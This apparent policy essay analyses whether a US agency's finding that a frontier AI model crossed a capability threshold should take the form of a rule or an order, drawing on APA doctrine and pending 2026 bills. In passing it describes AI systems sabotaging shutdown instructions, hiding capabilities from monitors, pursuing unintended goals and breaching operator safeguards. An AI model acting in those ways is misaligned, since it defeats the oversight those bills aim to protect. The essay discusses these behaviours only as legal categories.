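# Rule or order: the legal form of a government finding that a frontier AI model has crossed a capability threshold

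## What a capability determination is, and what US law calls a rule and an order

A capability determination is an official finding that an AI model, or a class of models, can do something that triggers legal duties or restrictions. This could be helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or doing the work of AI researchers. Lawmakers who want to impose duties only on the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, need a threshold above which those duties apply. They can define it by test results, computing power or a description of what a model can do, but someone then has to decide which models exceed it.

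A threshold based on computing power is the easiest to apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the amount of computation used to train a model is a single number, which a developer can estimate before training begins and others can verify. But computation is only a proxy for what the model can do, and as algorithms improve, developers may get dangerous capabilities from less of it. A threshold based on capabilities avoids that problem, but capabilities are hard to measure well and generally can't be measured until the model exists. So by the time an agency can make a finding, it is usually looking at one model from one company, even if the law it administers covers the whole industry.

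A US agency can issue its finding as a rule, which usually covers a whole class of companies, or as an order, which usually decides one company's case. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets default procedures for federal agencies and for court review of their actions, has different procedures for each legal form.

### No general statute is in force

As of early December 2026, no US statute creates a general power to make capability determinations. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan proposal for federal safety requirements, announced an outline, with the bill text to follow (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan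 AI Safety Legislation*). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) describes a federal standard as something the November midterms could bring. Sponsors of any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January will have to start again.

The pending bills also differ in form. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bases coverage on computing power (more than 10²⁶ operations) and money. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A Commerce Department official could raise those figures by regulation. Each large developer, however, would set and publish its own capability thresholds, and would itself use them to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch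 Act is much closer to the order form. It would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

Some governments have acted, but their measures either address other matters or are voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, but companies' participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists mandatory testing before release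 among the options Congress might still consider.

### The four parts of a determination

With no statute to work from, an invented one has to do. Suppose Congress imposes duties on any model able to automate AI research. (The capability itself is not far-fetched as a legal category. A pending Senate bill on AI testing, in the text at Congress.wiki, includes "automated AI development capabilities" among the things that tests should look for. The bill's stated purpose, which ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces, is to give Congress data for later oversight.)

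The agency in charge assembles a fixed set of 40 research tasks and sets the threshold at a score of 20. It runs Company A's newest model on them and gets a score of 23. Company A runs the same model on the same tasks and gets 18. Company B has a similar model, which nobody has tested.

Any finding against Company A has to contain a threshold (20 tasks out of 40), a test method, a factual result for one model (23 or 18), and a legal consequence (the statute's duties now apply to this developer for this model). The test method covers which tasks are used, how much time and computing power the model gets for each, what tools it may use, who runs the test, and who marks the answers.

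The threshold and the test method look general, since the same "20 of 40" would apply to Company B or to a company founded next year. Both are also at least partly policy choices, because no experiment can show that a model becomes "able to automate AI research" at 20 tasks rather than 17 or 25. The result and the consequence look particular. A score of 23 is a fact about one model on one occasion, Company A has its own evidence disputing that score, and the resulting duties fall on Company A alone.

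A dispute about the result can turn out to be a dispute about the method. If the agency gave the model more time or better tools than Company A did, both scores may be accurate, and the disagreement is about which test conditions should count for every developer. Chance could also explain the gap. If the tasks are independent, chance alone gives the score from a single run a standard deviation of up to about 3 tasks (the square root of 40 × ½ × ½ is 3.2), and the difference between two runs a standard deviation of up to about 4.5, so a gap of 5 is unremarkable. How many runs are enough is also a question of method that would come up for every developer.

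Legal definitions combine these parts differently. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in 2025, described its threshold in words, as "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, and specified no test. It also set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which left little room for dispute about method. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, has both a general and a particular route for classifying a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. Under the general route, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes it has above 10²⁵ operations. Under the particular route, a model qualifies if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

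### The definitions in the APA

Section 551 of title 5 of the US Code defines "rule" and "order", and the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* gives the definitions in full. A rule is a statement by an agency that has "general or particular applicability", takes effect in the future, and is meant to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy. Statements about an agency's own organization and procedure are also rules. An order is an agency's final disposition of any matter "other than rule making but including licensing". Adjudication is the process that produces an order.

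The second definition, that of an order, covers any final agency decision made without making a rule. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021) quotes a federal appeals court that described adjudication, the process of making an order, as "virtually any agency action that is not rulemaking". Whether a decision is a rule or an order therefore depends mostly on the definition of a rule.

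Under that definition, a rule may have "particular" applicability, which means that it may concern only one company. ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a chapter in a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States (a federal agency that studies how other agencies make decisions), calls the wording somewhat confusing. It explains that the drafters apparently wanted agencies to be able to use the looser procedures for rules when setting rates and approving corporate reorganizations, which often concern a single firm. Courts have given the wording some effect. In *Anaconda Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, a 1973 case that Harrington and Sheffner describe, the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed a regulation that would apply to only one company. The Tenth Circuit held that the agency did not owe the company a trial-type hearing before issuing the regulation, because it would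 affect many other interested parties and groups.

Harrington and Sheffner note that courts still often classify actions by the ordinary distinction, in which rules are general and prospective, while orders are specific and retrospective. A capability determination fits neither description very well, because it rests on a present fact, a test score, and is meant to change what a company must do from now on.

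Under section 551, licensing decisions are orders by definition. A license includes a permit, certificate, approval, registration or any "other form of permission", and licensing includes suspending, withdrawing, limiting or attaching conditions to one. If Congress required developers to get approval before releasing a model, each decision to grant or refuse approval would therefore seem to be an order, whatever the agency called it. If Congress only attached duties to models over a threshold, section 551 would leave more room to treat a finding that a model had crossed it as a rule.

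Congress can also specify the legal form in the statute. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) point out in *Defining “Frontier AI”* that an agency definition normally needs rulemaking to be binding, but that Congress may authorize an agency to extend a definition itself. Their example is the federal pesticide statute, which defines "pest" to include any organism that the head of the agency "declares to be a pest".

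### Four procedural boxes

The APA also divides proceedings into formal and informal. A proceeding is formal when another statute requires the agency, in these or equivalent words, to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Combined with the division between rules and orders, this gives four categories.

| | Rulemaking (produces a rule) | Adjudication (produces an order) |
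|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | Trial-type hearing before the agency issues the rule; sections 553(c), 556 and 557. Rare. | Trial-type hearing, usually before an administrative law judge, and a decision on a closed record; sections 554, 556 and 557. |
| **Informal** | Published proposal, written comments, final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose; section 553. Most rules. | No trial-type hearing under the APA; a few default provisions, plus whatever due process or another statute requires. Most agency decisions. |

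In informal rulemaking, also called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments and answers the important ones. Agencies issue the vast majority of their rules this way (Garvey 2017, *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*). Formal rulemaking is rare because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973) that agencies must use it only when a statute specifically calls for a hearing on the record, and few statutes do.

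Informal procedure is even more common for orders than for rules. ACUS calls informal adjudication "by far the most prevalent form of governmental action", and its *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023) refers to a "vast number" of federal adjudications in which the law requires no evidentiary hearing. The label "informal" covers very different proceedings, from immigration court cases with opposing lawyers and witnesses to a consular officer's short interview with a visa applicant. They share only the fact that the APA's trial-type provisions do not govern them. Harrington and Sheffner cite a count of 1,931 administrative law judges in 2017, and a 2018 study that found at least 10,831 other adjudicators, most of them patent examiners.

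Law students learn a two-by-two table that divides agency action into rules and orders, each either formal or informal. Open Casebook's *APA Designated Processes* prints the table with a note about Bremer's *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022), which accepts the division between formal and informal for rules but rejects it for orders. Bremer reads the 1946 Act as making informal and formal adjudication stages of one process rather than alternatives. Courts and agencies still use the four categories, so the table remains the right description of current practice.

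The invented statute does not mention a hearing on the record, so both versions of the agency's finding would probably fall in the bottom row.

### The same finding, written twice

As a rule, the finding might read:

> A model can automate AI research if it completes at least 20 of the 40 tasks in Appendix A under the conditions in Appendix B. From 1 July, every developer of such a model must carry out the duties in the Act.

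This rule binds Company A, Company B and every other developer, including ones that do not exist yet, without naming Company A. The agency might cite the score of 23 in its explanation as evidence that models this capable now exist, but the rule does not resolve the dispute over that score. Unless Appendix B specifies whose test run counts, Company A can still claim that its model scores 18 and that the duties do not apply. Company B has to test its model or risk breaking the law without knowing it.

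As an order, the finding might read:

> The agency finds that Company A's model completed 23 of 40 research tasks in the agency's test; that a model which completes 20 or more can automate AI research; and that Company A must carry out the Act's duties for this model.

Here the agency resolves the dispute over the score in favor of its own run. It also adopts the line of 20, but only as a step in its reasoning about Company A.

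The words "or particular" also make a hybrid possible. The agency could issue a one-sentence regulation stating that, from 1 July, Company A's model counts as able to automate AI research. That regulation fits the text of section 551(4) because it has future effect, prescribes law, and concerns one company. But it also looks very much like the outcome of Company A's case, and a court might well call it an order.

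The order in its plain form binds only Company A, and only for the model the agency tested. Company B can keep building and selling its own very similar model until the agency tests that one too. Company B's lawyers would certainly read the order, though, because an agency that has decided one case this way will probably decide the next one the same way.

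## The case for deciding by general rule

A rule that sets the threshold at 20 tasks binds Company A and Company B on the same day, whereas an order binds only the company it names. Much of the case for rules comes from this difference, and lawyers had developed that case long before anyone proposed regulating AI.

In the 1950s American agencies made much of their policy one case at a time. If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) thought a sales practice was deceptive, it brought a case against one business that used it, and other businesses learned from the decision whether their own practices were allowed. Critics wanted agencies to write more rules. Shapiro's *The Choice of Rulemaking Or Adjudication in the Development of Administrative Policy* (1965) is the classic treatment. Robinson (1970), in *The Making of Administrative Policy*, followed Shapiro's discussion closely but thought that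 people had overstated the advantages of rules. In *Back to Basics* (1981), published five years before he joined the Supreme Court, Scalia made the case for rules briefly and with some doubts.

### The classic argument

In 1964, the FTC issued a rule requiring health warnings on all cigarette packs and cartons. Robinson quotes the agency as saying that proceeding case by case could be "prohibitively time-consuming, costly, and inefficient" and that a rule would give the industry "fair and evenhanded" treatment. Uneven treatment was a real worry because the courts do little to prevent it. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958) and *FTC v. Universal-Rundle* (1967), the Supreme Court let the agency enforce an order against one violator before, or even without, taking action against competitors in the same position. By analogy, Company A probably couldn't delay an order against it by pointing out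 that nobody had tested Company B.

The cigarette example did not persuade Robinson. There were only a handful of cigarette makers, and the FTC could have joined them all in one proceeding. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, so an agency could test each one's newest model in the same month and issue a batch of orders. But that batch couldn't include a company that doesn't exist yet, or one that the agency has never heard of. A rule would bind those companies too, at least on paper. (Robinson adds that an agency still has to enforce a rule against one company at a time, so some unevenness survives.)

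Kenneth Culp Davis, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was more enthusiastic about rules than any of these writers. In his 1969 book *Discretionary Justice*, he asked how to reduce the injustice that officials cause when the law leaves the choice to them. He proposed abolishing unnecessary discretion and "confining", "structuring" and "checking" the rest, with rules as the main way of confining it. A review of the book, also titled *Discretionary Justice* (Reiss, 1970), quotes Davis's description of rulemaking procedure as "one of the greatest inventions of modern government" and a warning that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". An official who can choose which models to test has that power. By not testing Company B's models, the official could let the company escape the duties for years without making a finding in its favor that a rival could challenge.

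Davis wanted the "optimum degree" of control for each power, not the maximum. Reiss, a sociologist, complained that the book never explained how to find that optimum and gave no evidence that following its advice would produce more justice. The complaint is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who recommends rules for AI today. The book was influential nonetheless. In a *Foreword* to a symposium on it, Havighurst (1972) credited Davis with much of the impetus for reforms that ACUS was then urging on several agencies.

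Scalia explained that a rule also gives companies time to adjust before it takes effect, whereas an agency that makes new policy in a case may hold someone to a requirement that wasn't clearly known at the time. This matters to AI developers because they pay for training before anyone can measure what the model can do. Robinson called the contrast "greatly overdrawn" because the cigarette rule would have affected existing practices just as much as a set of orders, and an agency can postpone the effect of an order if fairness requires it. Similarly, a capability rule that takes effect on 1 July would apply to models that developers finished training in March.

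For later models, the warning is partial. Company A would know before training that the threshold was 20 tasks, but not whether its model would complete 19 or 23. A threshold based on computing power gives fuller warning.

Another argument for rulemaking is that more people can participate. Scalia pointed out that in a case between an agency and one company, the agency can make policy that will govern a third party who had no right to be heard. In rulemaking, anyone can comment, including rival developers, customers and independent researchers. Robinson replied that agencies can invite outsiders into a case too, through written briefs or as full parties, and that people who comment on a rule are often only shallowly involved. Scalia also worried that large organizations would use the comment process to put political pressure on technical decisions. For capability determinations, the value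 of wide participation seems to depend on the question. Many people could usefully comment on whether the line belongs at 17, 20 or 25 tasks, but few outside Company A and the agency would know anything about whether the company's model really scored 23.

A rule can also settle questions that would otherwise come up in every case. The Federal Communications Commission limited by rule how many stations one owner could hold, then dismissed Storer Broadcasting's application for another station without the "full hearing" that the statute gave applicants. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956) and took the same approach to natural-gas contracts in *FPC v. Texaco* (1964). If a valid capability rule fixed the time, tools and number of runs for each test, Company A probably couldn't reopen those choices in its own case, though it could still argue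 that the agency had run the test badly.

Rules have mostly lost one of their old advantages. Scalia thought agencies preferred them mainly because taking written comments was far easier than holding the court-like hearings that most significant adjudication involved. An order under the invented statute would probably need no such hearing, so making a capability determination by rule is likely to require more procedure than making it by order.

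### Published criteria without rulemaking

The AI arguments of 2026 began with the more basic complaint that nobody outside the government knew the criteria. Executive Order 14409 asked developers to give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. The White House then said it would keep the framework for these reviews secret.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified. But De Mooy argues that the government should publish the categories of capability that bring a model under review, the standard of evidence, and the process by which the director of the National Security Agency decides. This is meant to let developers know, while a model is still in training, whether it will face review. De Mooy cites export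 control as a precedent, since the government has long published thresholds such as encryption key lengths and processor performance while keeping its own assessment methods classified.

That demand doesn't require notice-and-comment rulemaking, since Congress could write the criteria into a statute or an agency could publish them as guidance. De Mooy also asks for a written explanation of each decision, a closed list of possible outcomes and an appeal to another government authority. Those measures make individual decisions fairer and would work well in a system of orders.

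The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes AI licensing in general, makes a similar complaint in a commentary. It calls heavy pre-approval of the kind used for new drugs "deeply flawed", but argues that a licensing system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow scientific criticism and appeal. The White House's informal control of model releases had little or none of that. Cato considers this control worse than formal licensing because it is "obscure, untraceable, and essentially undisputable".

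Cato's commentary proposes a statute with clear limits and states no preference for rules over orders. Its comparison with drug approval points toward orders, since approving or refusing a drug is a form of licensing. Cato's argument against secret pressure is strong, but a properly run system of orders would address that problem about as well as a rule.

In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident", roughly, as an agent doing something significant that nobody told it to do and breaching its operator's safeguards in the process. Developers can read this general definition in advance, but following it is optional. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would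 give it legal force.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

One pending bill does call for rules. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment, after consulting developers and outside experts as appropriate. The regulations would set "capability or other thresholds" to determine which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and would designate those models and developers as covered. Rep. Moran's office says the framework would avoid "unnecessary burden on industry". The bill contains no exemption from the APA's rulemaking procedures, so public notice and comment would presumably be required in addition to the consultation.

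A covered developer would have to report certain events to the Secretary within seven days of learning of them. One such event is evidence that a covered model has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" the research and development of advanced AI. The developer would have to report this only if the model did so "when unprompted" and the developer knows or reasonably believes that the event could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Read literally, the "when unprompted" condition might exclude the score of 23 in the invented example, because the agency gave the model the tasks.

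The ability to automate AI research could also matter earlier, when the Secretary sets the thresholds for which models are covered. In setting them, the Secretary must give "particular weight" to whether a model is capable of reportable activity or presents a significant risk of it.

Under the bill, the Secretary both sets thresholds and designates each company by regulation. Designating companies this way is unusual, since one might expect the Secretary to do it by order. The bill covers only models that the Secretary has designated, so a model that exceeds the threshold is not covered until a regulation designates it.

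The Secretary could do this by listing models by name. An entry for Company A's model would be a rule of particular applicability, like the one-sentence regulation described earlier, and a court might still call it an order. Davis would not have objected to such a list in principle, given the book's statement, which Reiss quotes, that "a rule need not contain any generalization". But each new model would require amending the regulations, normally with a new proposal and another round of comments.

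Alternatively, the regulations could designate a class, such as every model that completes at least 20 of the 40 tasks. New models that met the definition would then be covered automatically, but the dispute over Company A's score would remain unresolved until someone brought an enforcement case. The text seems to allow either approach.

The bill treats modified models separately. A company that fine-tunes or otherwise substantially changes a covered model becomes a covered developer if it does so in a manner "that the Secretary determines causes the model to meet a threshold". This is a finding about what one company did to one model, and the bill doesn't specify what form it must take. Under another provision, the Secretary must add new kinds of reportable events "by rulemaking". The absence of those words here suggests that an order would be enough, though that is an inference from the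 drafting.

Enforcement would also be by order. The Secretary could, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, impose civil penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

The bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using the information in the reports to regulate the developer that submitted it or to bring an enforcement action against that developer. It makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty itself and for responding to or preventing a risk to national security or public safety. If Company A reported that its model had automated AI research, an agency that wanted to impose heavier duties on the company under another statute might have to prove the capability from other evidence, unless the second exception applied.

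The House referred the bill, H.R. 9477, to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, became cosponsors in August, and PolicyRisk listed no roll-call votes at that time. The bill does not appear to have moved since.

### Objections to rules, and the replies

A rule sets its threshold in advance, so it will be wrong about some models. A threshold of 20 completed tasks would cover a model that completes 22 routine ones but miss a model that completes only 15, including the hardest. De Mooy points out that developers can arrange their training to stay under a computing-power threshold, and that later fine-tuning can add abilities without crossing it. Some risks also come from several models working together, and a test of one model won't find those.

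The usual reply is that the agency can grant waivers. In *Storer*, the Supreme Court upheld the limit on stations partly because the FCC's procedures let applicants ask for an exception. In *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), a federal appeals court reversed the FCC for refusing to give "serious consideration" to a waiver request, so an agency that has a waiver procedure can't ignore it.

But waivers only help with models that a rule covers by mistake, because no developer will apply to have its model covered. To cover the model that completed 15 tasks, the agency would have to amend the rule or have the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission does under the AI Act. In the US, using such a power would usually mean issuing an order.

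Developers might also train their models to score below the threshold. If the 40 tasks were public, Company A could train its model to fail enough of them to stay under 20 while leaving it able to do similar research. De Mooy's combination of a public screen with classified tests suggests that keeping the tasks out of the rule could address this. The rule would state the capability, the threshold and the general test conditions, while the agency would keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly.

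Keeping the test tasks secret would make gaming much harder, but it would also lose some of the rule's advantages. Company A couldn't run the secret tasks itself, so it would know less about where it stood before the agency tested its model. Outsiders couldn't comment usefully on tasks they hadn't seen. And the agency would have to test each model itself, which brings back the company-by-company findings that the rule was supposed to make less important.

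A rule written for one generation of models may also fit the next one badly. A threshold of 20 tasks might cover only a few exceptional models this year and almost everything on the market two years later. De Mooy wants the government to have the authority to update its criteria as the technology changes, and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would allow its financial thresholds to rise by regulation. Moran's bill would let the Secretary add reportable capabilities and issue further regulations, but it sets no date for reviewing the thresholds.

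Reviewing rules on a fixed schedule would help, but in 1981 Scalia counted mandatory review of old rules among the burdens likely to push agencies back to deciding case by case.

An agency could avoid frequent revision by writing the rule in very general terms. Scalia's example was a safety standard under which "children's toys shall be designed to minimize risk of electrical shock". Such a standard rarely goes out of date, but it leaves the important decisions, about which designs are safe enough, to later cases against individual manufacturers. A rule covering "any model able to automate AI research" would last for the same reason, but the agency would still have to choose the tasks, the test conditions and the passing score one company at a time.

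## The case for deciding by an order to one company

An agency that has to settle the details company by company anyway could start without a rule. It would test one company's model, decide what to do about it, and write a general threshold only after seeing several more models. Some 2026 proposals work roughly this way.

### Facts about one model

The danger from a model depends on more than its test score. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and would be subject to the laws it proposes.)

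Suppose a test gave Company B's model a score of 23, the same as Company A's. Company A sells access only to customers it has checked, and monitors what they do, while Company B lets anyone download its model. A rule based on the score alone would treat the two alike. The agency could write safeguards into the rule, but it would have to describe in advance every safeguard that counts, and developers keep inventing new ones. The agency could instead use orders to tell Company A to switch off one capability for most customers and Company B not to release its model.

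Much of the evidence is also confidential. A framework for legislation that Anthropic published in June (Anthropic 2026) would forbid outside evaluators to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size, and would let developers remove trade secrets and dangerous details from their public reports. People commenting on a proposed rule would see little of this evidence. Company A already has most of the evidence about its own model, so the agency could give the company its findings without publishing them.

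An agency can also learn from its first few cases. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic favored transparency requirements because it was not yet clear what form the main risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a high risk that laws written then would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important dangers. He was writing about statutes, but an agency that set the threshold at 20 tasks before testing any models would run a similar risk. After issuing five or six orders, an agency would have a much better idea of whether 20 was a sensible number.

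### How long rules take

Supporters of orders also argue that a dangerous model may cause harm before a comment period ends. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules as case studies. They took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Towns (2009), a letter from a member of Congress to the White House budget director, gives GAO's averages by agency: about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven at the Food and Drug Administration.

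Sixteen case studies can't give a reliable average for the whole government, and the agencies' own data were poor. During the audit, only the Department of Transportation gave GAO data showing that it routinely tracked when its rules reached each stage. Officials told GAO that the work before a rulemaking officially begins has no fixed length and is sometimes a major part of the process.

Other counts give shorter times. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 13 months, but agencies vary widely. The EPA's air office typically needs two and a half years for a significant rule, and the four rules that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration completed in the study period took a decade on average. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors stronger regulation, used more than 20 years of the government's regulatory agendas for *Regulatory Delays Reach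 New Heights*, which covers only rules with large economic effects. Those rules took 2.4 years on average, and the ones finished in 2015 took 3.4. A rule on frontier AI would probably be closer to Public Citizen's figures than to the 13-month median, because some very rich companies would have a lot at stake.

Scholars disagree about whether rulemaking has slowed. According to the "ossification" thesis, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies can't make necessary rules in a reasonable time and often avoid making them at all. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Interior Department's agencies proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with the years after. They found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification. Even in the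 later period, these agencies issued historically large numbers of rules relatively quickly.

Yackee and Yackee (2010) had already studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*. They concluded that the results "largely disconfirm" the thesis, and that procedural constraints may even speed rules up, at least while a proposal is fairly new. For *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and found that those agencies also issue numerous rules.

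Richard Pierce, a law professor, was not persuaded by the 2012 study. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, published by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he argues that rulemaking takes too long because the people who know the agencies' work best regard the delays as a serious problem. The disagreement is partly between two different questions, whether rulemaking has slowed and whether it is too slow. The Yackees' evidence is good reason to doubt that it has become much slower, but rulemaking can keep the same speed for decades and still be too slow for AI.

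Whether a rulemaking is too slow depends on how fast the models change. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports on an essay in which Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a rival caught up with the leader every four months, this would happen about three times during a 13-month rulemaking and twelve times during a four-year one. The comparison is rough because the gap between companies is not the same as the time between one company's releases. The time between releases can also change quickly. For example, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general release of new advanced models.

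The comparison also matters only while there is no rule or the rule is out of date. A good rule already in force covers the next model on the day a developer finishes it. An agency that proceeds by order has to start again with each model, and testing each one properly also takes time.

### From test rules to test orders

Congress has already given one agency the choice between rules and orders for a similar problem. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could require manufacturers to test a chemical for harmful effects only by making a rule. EPA officials estimated that such a rule could take two to ten years. In 2016 Congress amended the Act so that the agency could also require tests by order. When it does, it must explain why an order is warranted instead of a rule or an agreement with the manufacturers.

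The change removed the comment period, but the EPA did not issue its first batch of orders under the new power until January 2021, four and a half years after the amendment. It still had to decide which chemicals to study and which tests to require, which takes time whatever the legal form. An order can also fail in court, as a later one did in *Vinyl Institute v. EPA* (2024).

This is a fairly close but imperfect analogy for AI testing. A test order only requires a company to produce information. An order that stops a company from releasing its main product would meet much stronger resistance, and the agency would need to prepare it more carefully.

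### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) relies more clearly on orders than any other pending bill. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

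Covered incidents come in four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

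All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens during structured testing, so Company A's score of 23 could not trigger an order, even if the Secretary found it alarming. The bill mostly responds to what a system has done, so its orders would only sometimes amount to capability determinations. The third kind of incident comes closest, because the Secretary could not find that a system had hidden a capability without also finding that it had the capability. The fourth is so broad that, read literally, it could cover almost any deployed AI agent that does something outside its task.

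The order would go to "the covered entity at issue" and would require action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, such as suspending one account, cutting off all users or shutting the system down. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behavior), warn users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied.

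The Secretary could issue the order without first holding a hearing. The company would then have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so the company would have a result within a week of the order. It could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

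The bill still leaves much to rules. At first it would cover AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from such a system. Within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, the Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule, considering the systems' capabilities among other factors. On the same schedule, the Secretary would have to make rules requiring companies to report covered incidents within 15 days and to maintain the ability to stop their systems. When writing these rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated scheme with milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

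Under this bill, rules would determine who must be ready for an order, and orders would deal with the emergency itself. The bill has no exemption from notice and comment, so 90 days looks very optimistic compared with GAO's four years.

### Power to block a model or a training run

Anthropic's June framework goes further in one respect, because it would let a government agency act before anything had gone wrong. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and have an independent evaluator examine the results.

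The framework offers several enforcement options. Under one, an agency could act if the developer had not done the required assessments, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

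The framework includes optional limits on these powers. Under one option, the agency could not rely on its own view of the risk, so the capability determination would in effect come from the developer or the evaluator. Under another, the agency would have to sue, and any ban would come from a judge. If a catastrophe were imminent, provisional measures could take effect at once and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. An agency with both limits would have much less power than the Secretary under the Kill Switch bill. It would still have more than OpenAI proposed eight days earlier, since the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

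Amodei's November essay extends the idea to models that a company never releases. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes its proposal that the government be able to block both commercial releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" so that these decisions are not arbitrary or secretive. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should have the power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

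The essay also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The standard period looks like a general rule, while an extension for one model would look more like an order. Someone would also have to make a capability determination for each new model, deciding whether it was much more capable than the last.

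Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the problem of speed from a different direction. They think Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could license frontier models, and that ordinary procedure would then make the agency too slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take up to 90 more. That comes to as much as eight months before counting any time for drafting. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires White House approval before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies, could add what they put at up to 208 days. (The steps they list actually add up to 268, if one includes the final White House review.)

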